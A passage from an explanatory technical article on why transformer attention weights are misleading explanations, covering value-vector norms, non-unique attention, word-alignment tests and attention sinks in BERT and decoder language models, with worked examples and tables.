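# Why attention weights alone mislead: value-vector norms and non-unique attention

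## What an attention head computes, and why its weights are read as explanations

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It has a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Attention is the part of each layer that lets one token's new vector draw on the other tokens' vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models still use it.

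An attention head gives each pair of tokens an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1 that is one token's share in the update of another. Researchers often plot these weights as a heatmap, a grid with one cell per pair, and read the strongest cells as a record of which words mattered to the model. Two results that follow from the same short formula undercut that reading. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for long inputs many different sets of weights give exactly the same output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that the weights don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply.

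### How one head works

A transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel, each called a head. The first transformer had eight heads per layer. BERT-base, the Google language model that both papers study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In both models, each head's value vectors contain 64 numbers (the head dimension), while the token vectors are several times longer.

Suppose the head is computing the update for token *i*. It multiplies that token's vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix to obtain a query. From the vector of every token *j*, including *i* itself, it computes a key and a value with two further learned matrices:

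$$q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K + b_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V + b_V$$

Queries and keys only set the weights. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and divides it by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key, here $\sqrt{64} = 8$. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of vectors with many coordinates tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would push the next step into a region where the gradients used in training almost vanish. For example, if the 64 coordinates of both vectors are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance 64.

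The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

If three tokens have scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1, which sum to 20, so the weights are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing.

Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to the full length of a token vector:

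$$y_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues write this last step for all heads at once. The layer concatenates the heads' results and multiplies the combined vector by one large matrix. Each head's result is multiplied only by its own block of rows in that matrix, so this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs.

### The output as a sum over tokens

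Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term first and adding afterwards. Kobayashi and colleagues use this to move $W_O$ inside the sum:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

Token *j* contributes $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the update of token *i*, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector of token *j*. An attention heatmap shows $\alpha_{ij}$ but not $f(x_j)$. Within one head, $f(x_j)$ is the same whichever token is being updated, and the weight can only shorten it.

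Brunner and colleagues write the same formula in matrix form. The rows of the value matrix *T* are the transformed value vectors of all tokens, and the rows of the matrix *A* are the weights. The head's output for the whole input is *AT*.

The smallest useful example has three tokens and one-dimensional vectors, so each transformed value vector is a single number. In this example, the numbers are 0, +1 and −1, and the weights are the ones computed above.

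| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | +1 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |

The output is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A heatmap would highlight token 1, which adds nothing to the output, and leave the two tokens that produce all of it nearly blank.

Token 1 still affects the output. The weights must sum to 1, so a large weight on a token with a near-zero value vector shrinks what the other tokens in the head contribute. Without token 1, softmax would give tokens 2 and 3 weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would be 0.50, five times as large.

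### Four terms from linear algebra

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its norm by the same number, so 0.1 × (3, 4) has norm 0.5. The norm of a token's contribution is therefore its attention weight times the norm of its transformed value vector. For the three tokens in the example, this gives 0, 0.15 and 0.05. Token 3's minus sign is lost because the norm measures only length, not direction.

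Vectors are linearly dependent if at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3) are dependent, because the last is twice the first plus three times the second. The first two alone are independent.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains. A matrix with those three vectors as its rows has rank 2. Rank can never exceed the number of columns, and *T* has a tighter bound. Every row of *T* started out as a value vector of 64 numbers, so the rank of *T* is at most 64 however many tokens the input has.

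The left null space of a matrix is the set of row vectors that give zero when they multiply the matrix from the left. The entries of each vector are coefficients for a combination of the rows that equals zero. For the matrix above, (2, 3, −1) is in the left null space because twice the first row plus three times the second minus the third is (0, 0). The dimension of the left null space is the number of rows minus the rank, here 3 − 2 = 1, so every other vector in it is a multiple of this one.

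The left null space of *T* contains the changes to the attention weights that leave the head's output unchanged. In the running example, *T* is a single column with entries 0, +1 and −1, so its rank is 1 and its left null space has two dimensions. This space contains every change that shifts the weights of tokens 2 and 3 by the same amount, whatever happens to the weight of token 1. For example, moving 0.05 from token 1 to each of tokens 2 and 3 gives weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. They are still positive and sum to 1, and the output is still 0.10.

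### How heatmaps became explanations

Plots of attention weights are older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent network that translated English into French. They plotted the weights as greyscale grids, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter cells for larger weights. They took the grids to show which source positions were "more important" for each translated word. In one grid, the French "zone" lines up with the English "Area", skipping two words, because the two languages order the phrase differently. In translation, anyone who knows both languages can check this reading of the weights without relying on the model, by seeing which words translate which.

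Vaswani and colleagues carried the habit over to the transformer. They named "more interpretable models" as a side benefit of their design and reported that attention in many heads seemed to reflect the syntax and meaning of the sentence. Two years later, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They called attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning: how much a word will count when the model computes the next representation of the current word. This is nearly right, but the weight is a multiplier, so it measures how much a word counts only if the vectors it multiplies are of similar size.

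Their findings made that condition easy to overlook. They treated each head as a simple parser that links every word to the word it attends to most, excluding BERT's special tokens. A head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset. Another linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best such rule. BERT had received no training in grammar. Results like these are good evidence about where the weights go, but they don't measure how much the model's output depends on those weights.

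According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, researchers rarely stated the assumption that strongly attended tokens matter for the decision, even as attention plots became ubiquitous. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, reproduced the well-established routine built on this assumption as faithfully as they could. They extracted the weights from each layer and head, drew heatmaps and arc diagrams, picked out the strongest links, traced them as relations between words, and compared the pattern with what linguistics would predict. Then they deliberately disrupted the model by shuffling the token embeddings, adding noise to the attention scores or swapping positions. The maps still looked linguistically structured. This is a judgement of appearance, but so is the final step of the routine, and passing that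 step is weak support for an explanation if a damaged model can also pass it.

Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that attention weights are still widely used to debug and analyse models, despite a dispute since 2019 over whether they explain anything. A 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, warns that clinical papers commonly confuse attention weights with importance scores. It gives the example of an anaesthetist who takes a high weight on one moment of a brain recording as proof that this moment caused the predicted depth of anaesthesia. Yet a paragraph later the review credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for such recordings, because one model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deep anaesthesia, as neurophysiology would suggest.

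### The separator puzzle

Clark and colleagues also found that BERT-base gives over half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 to SEP, a separator token that follows each paragraph and has no meaning of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of attention weights as explanations. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens in all. Evenly spread attention would give the two separators in a 128-token passage about 1/64 of the total.

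Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to the separator, SEP, when the head's function does not apply to the current word. They called this a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. For example, in the head that links direct objects to verbs, words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. It seems less likely that the separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to pick up. If it did, its own attention should range widely over the paragraph, but more than 90% of it goes to the two separators.

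To test the idea, they computed a gradient for each attention weight, which measures how fast BERT's error at guessing masked-out words changes as that weight changes. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator token SEP becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small. They concluded that attending more or less to SEP does not substantially change BERT's outputs.

So the token with the largest weights appears to have almost no effect. The rewritten formula removes much of the mystery. Write *L* for the error. Because the output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, the gradient for one weight is a dot product:

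$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)$$

The first factor is the same for every token *j* that contributes to the update of token *i*. If SEP has a far smaller gradient than the other tokens in that update, its transformed value vector must be short or point in a direction that hardly affects the error. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the first possibility and found that SEP's contributions in BERT are small.

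The gradient is incomplete evidence for a no-op because it measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed, which softmax does not allow. In the three-token example, the gradient for token 1 is zero, yet moving 0.10 of its weight to token 2 doubles the output from 0.10 to 0.20. Small gradients therefore support the claim that the separator itself adds little, but only an intervention on the model could show what would happen if the same attention went to other words.

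### Two separate faults

Reading an attention heatmap as an explanation has two faults. First, the heatmap shows how much the head scales each value vector but not how long that vector was. Second, when the number of tokens in the input exceeds the head dimension, many different patterns of weights would produce the same output, and the heatmap shows only one of them.

Attention weights can mislead because they don't reflect the size of the value vectors or because other weights can give the same output. Either problem can occur without the other. If two tokens have transformed value vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.9 and 0.1, no other weights give the same output because the vectors are linearly independent. But the first token contributes a vector of norm 0.009 and the second one of norm 0.1. If three tokens instead have values +1, −1 and +1 and weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights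 match the relative sizes of the contributions because the values have the same magnitude. But the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give the same output, 0.4, and a heatmap of them would highlight token 3 most strongly instead of token 1.

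## How the length of the value vector changes a token's contribution

An attention heatmap leaves out the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply, so the direct correction is to put them back. Kobayashi and colleagues measure what token *j* contributes to the update of token *i* by the norm of its weighted vector, and they call the method norm-based analysis:

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

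In the running example, the contributions of 0, 0.15 and 0.05 move token 1 from first place to last.

These contributions don't sum to 1, so they are hard to compare directly with attention weights. Dividing each by their total gives 0, 0.75 and 0.25. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) makes this adjustment for GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, so that norms can replace attention weights when predicting how long people take to read each word.

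A gradient with respect to the vectors would not fix the problem, because the derivative of the head's output with respect to $f(x_j)$ is just $\alpha_{ij}$. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, a method that measures how the output responds to a small change in a vector ignores the vector's length, just as the attention weight does.

Each head *h* in a layer has its own weight and its own transformed vector for token *j*. To measure the token's contribution to the whole layer, they add its weighted vectors over all heads and only then take the norm:

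$$\Big\|\sum_h \alpha_{ij}^h f^h(x_j)\Big\|$$

Summing the heads' contributions before taking norms can rank tokens differently from adding the heads' norms. Suppose a second head in the running example contributes +0.02, −0.10 and −0.05 from the three tokens. Added to the first head's 0, +0.15 and −0.05, these give totals of +0.02, +0.05 and −0.10, so token 3 contributes most to the layer. Adding the two heads' norms would give 0.02, 0.25 and 0.10 and rank token 2 first, although the second head cancels two thirds of what the first head adds from that token. Contributions from different tokens can also cancel, but the measure doesn't reflect this.

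Many implementations also add a fixed bias vector to the layer's output. The researchers leave it out because it is the same whatever the tokens are. The value bias $b_V$ is harder to leave out because it is inside $f(x)$ and so affects every token's norm. But the attention weights sum to 1, so its total effect on the head's output is always the same vector, $b_V W_O$. The norm therefore partly measures a constant that the head would add for any input.

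### Why some transformed vectors are longer than others

Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the norms of the transformed value vectors differ within each head of BERT-base. They ran the model on 992 sequences, averaging 122 tokens each, from the Wikipedia data that Clark and colleagues had compiled. For each of the 144 heads, they computed the coefficient of variation of $\|f(x)\|$, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

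Within an attention head, the standard deviation of the value-vector norms averages 0.22 times their mean, so a norm typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean. A vector at the top of this range is about 1.6 times as long as one at the bottom, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens when their attention weights are close, but not when one weight is ten times the other. The norms vary most in a head in layer 2, where they range from 0.96 to 12.66.

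Some of the spread could already be present in the token vectors that enter the head, but their lengths vary less, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12. The coefficient ranges from 0.06 in layer 7 to 0.23 in layer 12. Layer normalization, which rescales every token vector at the end of each layer, probably keeps the lengths similar.

The remaining candidate is *f* itself. A matrix stretches vectors by different factors depending on their direction, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest is 1.8 and the smallest is 1, two vectors of equal length can come out with one 1.8 times as long as the other. The researchers treated *f* as a matrix by appending a constant 1 to each token vector, which absorbs the bias, and plotted the singular values for randomly selected heads. In each one, the largest was at least 1.8 times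 the smallest. (The smallest here must mean the smallest that isn't zero. A head compresses a token vector of 768 numbers into a value vector of 64, so most directions vanish altogether.)

They concluded that the uneven lengths come mainly from *f*. This is plausible, but singular values only show how much *f* can stretch or shrink a vector, depending on its direction. Whether *f* accounts for the observed spread in lengths depends on the directions of BERT's token vectors, which the comparison doesn't measure.

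The correction applies at any input length, whereas effective attention, Brunner and colleagues' remedy for non-unique weights, is identical to the raw weights for short inputs.

### Special tokens and punctuation

An average spread of 0.22 matters because short vectors don't fall on tokens at random. BERT gives large attention weights to commas, periods, the separator SEP, and CLS, a token at the start of every input, but the contributions of all these tokens are generally small when measured by norms.

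Kobayashi and colleagues traced this to a negative relation between weight and vector length. They measured the relation with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| Token category | Number of pairs | Rank correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 34,886,592 | −0.69 |
| CLS | 17,443,296 | −0.34 |
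| Commas and periods | 182,838,528 | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | 1,944,928,224 | −0.06 |

When the separator token SEP receives a large attention weight, its transformed vector tends to be short. This pattern also holds across heads, since most heads that attend heavily to SEP transform it into a short vector. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that attention to SEP is a "no-op", because most of the head's weight then falls on a vector that adds little to the output. Attention sinks in decoder language models, which generate text from left to right, often have short value vectors too.

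For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and value-vector length is close to zero, so large weights don't systematically coincide with short vectors. A heatmap restricted to these words is still distorted because the vectors vary in length.

The paper is inconsistent about what these correlations compare. According to the main text, they relate the attention weight $\alpha$ to the norm $\|f(x)\|$. According to an appendix, they relate a token's average weight to the average norm of its weighted vector, with both averages taken over all the updates in the sequence. Within a head, $f(x_j)$ is the same in every update, so the second average is the first multiplied by $\|f(x_j)\|$. A correlation of −0.69 between these averages would mean that SEP contributes less, in absolute terms, where it receives more attention, which is a much stronger claim than that its vector is shorter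 there.

The number of pairs fits the main text better. Averaging would leave one pair for each CLS token in each head, or 992 × 144 = 142,848. The reported number is about 122 times as large, and the average sequence length is 122. So the researchers apparently used one pair for every update, without averaging.

The millions of pairs are therefore far from independent. Each CLS token has only one transformed vector per head, and its norm recurs in about 122 pairs. The correlations also pool all layers and heads, which mixes two possible effects. A head may attend more to SEP tokens with shorter vectors, or the heads that attend most to SEP may be the ones that shorten its vector. In either case, SEP contributes less than its weights suggest.

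### Frequent words

Periods and commas are the second and third most frequent items in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000, while SEP ranks 28th and CLS 50th. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that frequent words in general have short vectors. Google had not released BERT's training text, so they reconstructed it to count the words. For each token in their Wikipedia data, they then averaged the attention weight and the norm over all 144 heads and compared both averages with its frequency rank.

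The rank correlation with word frequency rank, where 1 is the most frequent word, is 0.75 for value-vector norms and 0.06 for attention weights. Rarer words therefore tend to have longer value vectors. A heatmap of attention weights leaves out this difference in length, so it tends to overstate common words such as "the" relative to rare ones, even when it excludes the special tokens.

The researchers interpret this as BERT reducing the influence of frequent words through the norm rather than the weight. That makes sense for a model trained largely to predict hidden words, since frequent words usually give fewer clues. Excluding special tokens, periods and commas, however, the correlations are 0.69 for norms and 0.28 for weights, so rarer ordinary words also receive somewhat more attention. The separators and punctuation marks, which are frequent and heavily attended, appear to hide this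 tendency in the full data. The relation is still much stronger for norms, but the contrast is smaller than the full-data correlations of 0.75 and 0.06 imply.

### Word alignment as an outside check

The BERT results show that norms and weights disagree, but not which is the better guide. Translation lets us partly check this because people can mark which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. Its encoder reads the German sentence, and its decoder produces the English one word by word. Each has six layers with four heads per layer. In source-target attention, the decoder supplies the queries and the encoder supplies the keys and values, so the formula for a contribution stays the same.

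For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest attention weight, summed over a layer's heads, or the largest norm, taken after summing the vectors over those heads. They fed the decoder the reference translation instead of its own output so that the words matched those human annotators had aligned. The test set has 508 sentence pairs.

The score is the alignment error rate, for which lower is better. The annotators mark sure links, *S*, and a wider set of possible links, *P*, which includes the sure ones. For a set of extracted links *A*, the rate is

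$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

For example, suppose there are 10 extracted links and 10 sure links. If 8 of the extracted links are sure and a ninth is possible, the rate is 1 − (8 + 9)/20 = 0.15, or 15%.

At each step the decoder reads one English word and produces the next, so the attention at that step can be assigned to either word. Suppose the decoder has just read "a" and must produce "student". In the earlier layers, the largest values fall on "ein", the German for "a", and in the later layers they fall on "Schüler", the German for "student". The input setting compares the chosen German word with the English word the decoder reads, and the output setting compares it with the word the decoder produces. The input setting is easier because the decoder is given that word and cannot get it wrong.

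The researchers trained the system five times with different random seeds and repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer. The table gives the average error rates in percent.

| Extraction method | Input, 4 heads | Output, 4 heads | Input, 8 heads | Output, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer, by weight | 29.8 | 47.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Best layer, by norm | 25.0 | 41.4 | 26.3 | 43.4 |
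| Mean over all layers, by weight | 68.5 | 68.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Mean over all layers, by norm | 60.4 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Layer with the highest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 | 26.5 | 83.7 |
| Head with the highest average norm | 35.5 | 87.1 | 24.9 | 87.2 |

Norm-based scores are higher than weight-based scores in every direct comparison. With four heads, the best norm-based layer scores 4.8 points higher than the best weight-based layer in the input setting and 6.3 points higher in the output setting. The 4.8-point difference is less certain because the weight-based score has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the five seeds. In both settings, the gains are small compared with the differences between layers.

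Two conventional programs that learn word alignments from translated text, fast_align and GIZA++, have error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. In its best layer, the norm method in the input setting does better than fast_align but worse than GIZA++. It also does better than a gradient-based method applied to a transformer, which has an error rate of 36.4 according to the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022).

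Choosing the best layer requires human alignments, which a user normally doesn't have. The last two rows of the table show the results of instead picking the layer or head whose contributions have the highest average norm. In the input setting with four heads, the highest-norm layer matches the best one, at 25.0. In the output setting, the highest-norm layer scores 83.0, far worse than the average layer. The highest-norm head is unreliable even in the input setting. Four of the five seeds scored between 23.6 and 25.7, but the fifth scored 77.5, raising the average to 35.5.

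Kobayashi and colleagues left the contrast between the settings to future work, but their observations about early and late layers suggest a simple explanation. Average norms don't depend on the setting, so the rule picks the same layer in both. If this layer attends to the German counterpart of the word just read, it will look accurate in the input setting and almost always wrong in the output setting. The correlations across heads fit this explanation. In one of the trained systems, heads with higher norms tended to have lower error rates in the input setting (a rank correlation of −0.44) and higher error rates in the output setting (0.56). The norm measures how much a head adds to the decoder's vector, not which English word the addition concerns.

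### Where the gain in alignment comes from

Much of the improvement may come from the token that marks the end of the German sentence. This token attracts large attention weights in the translation system, as special tokens do in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues kept it among the candidates and counted a link to it as no alignment. Because its transformed vector is short, it often ranks first by attention weight but not by the norm of its weighted vector.

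Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined the same German-English setup, again with five seeds. In the system they plotted, the end token's value vector was close to zero in every head. In one of the five seeds, the final punctuation mark had the near-zero vector instead, so which token has the short vector depends on the seed. When they set the attention weights on both tokens to zero and extracted alignments from the other raw weights, the error rate fell to 23.5 in the input setting and 39.3 in the output setting, slightly better than the 25.0 and 41.4 obtained with norms. Most or all of the advantage of norms in this test could therefore come from discounting one or two tokens with near-zero vectors, rather than from measuring the other words better.

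A method that agrees with annotators is also not necessarily faithful to the model. An English preposition often follows from the English words before it, so the decoder may need little from the German sentence to produce it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that for about 49% of prepositions and similar words, more than half of the attention went to the end token or the final punctuation mark, compared with about 7% of numerals. If the decoder took almost nothing from the German at that step, "no alignment" accurately describes its behaviour, even though an annotator would draw a link. The norm method always picks the largest contributor, however small the contribution, so it can score better by picking a German word that hardly affected the result.

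The input setting is also limited because it measures how well the decoder matches a word it already has, which reveals little about why it chose the next one. The output setting is closer to an explanation, but the norm method is wrong much more often there. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the error rate in that setting to 38.8 by measuring how close each contribution is to the layer's output instead of how long it is. They also caution that a human-like alignment is not necessarily a faithful explanation, or vice versa.

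### Other encoders and program code

A year after the BERT study, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) applied norms to more encoders in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. They tested BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a modified training procedure. They calculated the context-mixing ratio, the share of a token's update that comes from other tokens, and didn't repeat the correlations between weight and norm.

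By weight, the share that comes from other tokens is the attention weight the token doesn't give to itself. By norm, it is the length of the other tokens' combined contribution, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the token's own contribution. Suppose the head in the running example is updating token 2. The other tokens hold 0.85 of the weight, but their contributions add up to only −0.05, while token 2 contributes +0.15. The other tokens' share is therefore 85% by weight but 0.05/0.20 = 25% by norm.

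The table gives the average ratios on Wikipedia text for attention alone. The last column is the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its norm-based ratio.

| Model | Ratio by weight (%) | Ratio by norm (%) | Correlation with frequency rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 97.4 | 87.0 | −0.53 |
| BERT-base | 97.1 | 85.2 | −0.39 |
| BERT-base, 25 seeds | 96.1 | 85.2 | −0.23 |
| BERT-medium | 95.6 | 83.4 | −0.13 |
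| BERT-small | 96.2 | 85.3 | +0.26 |
| BERT-mini | 95.5 | 85.7 | −0.15 |
| BERT-tiny | 94.1 | 90.4 | −0.62 |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.7 | 87.8 | not tested |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.8 | 84.4 | not tested |

In every model, attention weights overstate how much a token takes from its context. BERT-base gave similar results on film reviews, news and a mixed-genre collection, all in English. Vector length is only part of the reason. The method adds the other tokens' vectors before taking the norm, so those vectors can also cancel one another.

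The frequency effect is less stable. A negative correlation means that frequent words draw more from their context and less from their own content, as would happen if frequent words had short vectors. The correlation is negative in BERT-large and BERT-base, though weaker in the 25 retrained copies than in the original. There is no consistent pattern in the smaller models. When the researchers included the rest of the attention block, the correlation strengthened to −0.71 in BERT-large and −0.54 in BERT-base, but was close to zero or positive in the four smaller models. They suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn to discount frequent words. They couldn't test RoBERTa because its training text was too difficult to reconstruct.

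The closest replication by another team is *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023), which studied CodeBERT, an encoder trained on code and its documentation, using 5,000 snippets each of Java and Python. The model's two special tokens, which correspond to CLS and SEP, received more attention on average than any type of code token, but measured by norm, they contributed less than identifiers and special symbols did. The separator result therefore holds for a model with different training data, in both programming languages.

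They also tested whether norms match the structure of code better than weights do. For each head, they took the token pairs with a norm above 0.3 and those with a weight above 0.3, and counted how many in each group shared a parent in the syntax tree, which shows how a program's parts nest. In the best head of layer 2, 83.4% of the pairs selected by norm shared a parent, compared with 54.8% of those selected by weight. In layer 4 the figures were 76.7% and 38.8%. Weights did better in layer 3, by 34% to 27.9%, and marginally in layer 7. For layer 10, the paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures, one favouring each measure.

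The threshold makes these percentages hard to compare. Attention weights already lie between 0 and 1, but Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to that range before applying the same threshold of 0.3. The two measures may therefore select very different numbers of pairs, and a stricter selection can raise the percentage even if the measure ranks tokens no better.

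## Why heavily attended tokens often carry small value vectors

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no token holds anything the head can use. In that case, the head can put most of its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector and add almost nothing to the update.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion instead of from left to right, derives a limit on what such a head can add. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

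$$\|y_i\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|$$

If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a vector of norm 0.1 and the rest to vectors of norm 1, its output has a norm of at most 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19.

Training can find this solution by small steps. Differentiating the softmax shows what happens to the output when the score of token *j* rises slightly:

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,\big(f(x_j) - y_i\big)$$

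Raising a token's attention score moves the output towards that token's transformed value vector. For token 1 in the running example, the derivative is 0.80 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.08, so a higher score moves the output towards zero. When a head's output makes the prediction worse, training can reduce that effect by raising the score of a token with a short vector.

### Sinks in decoder language models

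In decoder language models, the token that collects the spare weight is usually the first one. It is called an attention sink, a term from Xiao and colleagues, who described the pattern in 2023. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3 in sequences of 64 tokens. Evenly spread attention would give it about 0.07. These heads made up 77.0% of the total in GPT-2 XL, 92.5% in LLaMA2-7B, 97.5% in Mistral-7B and 99.0% in LLaMA3-8B. The meaning of the text matters little, since the share in LLaMA3-8B was still 91.2% when the input was randomly chosen tokens.

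The first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than the average for other tokens. Its keys are also much shorter, which would normally lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the dot products are still large.

Gu and colleagues measured value vectors before the output projection, which could make the short ones longer. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, measured them after the projection, so their measure is closer to the norm of $f(x)$ that Kobayashi and colleagues used for BERT. In Llama 3.1-8B, with the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the start-of-text token had much shorter vectors than the other tokens, on average over all layers and heads. So the pattern found for BERT's separator extends to decoders, but there it applies to the start-of-text token.

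*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the first token's value vector typically had 0.05 to 0.30 times the median norm in the same head. Accounting for norms therefore lowers a sink's apparent importance, but the sink can still contribute more than the other tokens combined. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.9 and a relative norm of 0.3 contributes a vector of norm 0.27, while tokens of median norm that share the remaining weight contribute at most 0.10 together. A sink's value vector also has a slightly negative cosine with the others, which are roughly perpendicular to each other or point in similar directions.

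Some attention sinks have large value vectors. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions. A large weight on the first token is therefore not enough to show that a head is idle.

### How training separates weight from length

To study the origin of attention sinks, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer, single-head transformer on sequences built from 64 characters. After most characters, the next one followed fixed probabilities, but after any of three trigger characters, the sequence repeated the character before the trigger. The head learned to copy these characters. At all other characters, where no copying was needed, it put its attention weight on the start token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Removing the head's output ruined the copying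 but left the other predictions intact.

Their explanation is that large weights and short vectors reinforce each other. While the start token's vector is small, training keeps raising its attention score, because this suppresses unwanted contributions from the other tokens. Once the token receives a large weight almost everywhere, any content in its vector interferes with almost every prediction, so training removes that content. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that each of these changes occurs when the other quantity is held fixed. The attention score grows with the logarithm of training time, and the vector shrinks to about an eighth of its initial length. The remaining vector raises the scores of all possible next characters equally, so it changes no prediction.

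The simplified model has equally good solutions without large scores, so the proof doesn't show that a sink has to form. But in an experiment that replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1, the start token gained no weight and its vector didn't shrink.

Similar changes appeared during the training of OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published its intermediate versions. In layer 24, the first token and the period came to receive between 90% and 100% of the attention, averaged over heads. Their value vectors shrank far below those of the other tokens, mainly between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. This evidence comes from one layer and one short prompt, and it shows only that the two changes overlapped in time.

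Gu and colleagues provide better evidence of cause because they controlled the value vector's length directly. They trained small LLaMA-style models of about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. In each head they added an artificial position with a learned key and a fixed value vector. The table gives the percentage of heads in which each position acted as a sink.

| Norm of the added value vector | Sink at added position (%) | Sink at first token (%) | Validation loss |
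|---|---|---|---|
| No added position | – | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| 0 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.1 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 3.7 | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 25.9 | 3.71 |

Heads use the added position as the attention sink when its value vector is short, and the first token when that vector is long. The validation loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changes. Adding a value vector without a key had little effect on the sink, which stayed at the first token in 17.5% of heads. A head needs both a key that attracts weight and a value small enough to do no harm.

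### Massive activations

Any word can be the first token, so the model needs a way to give every first token the same kind of key and value. Most large decoders do this with massive activations, a few coordinates of a token's vector that grow far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in the tokens that act as attention sinks.

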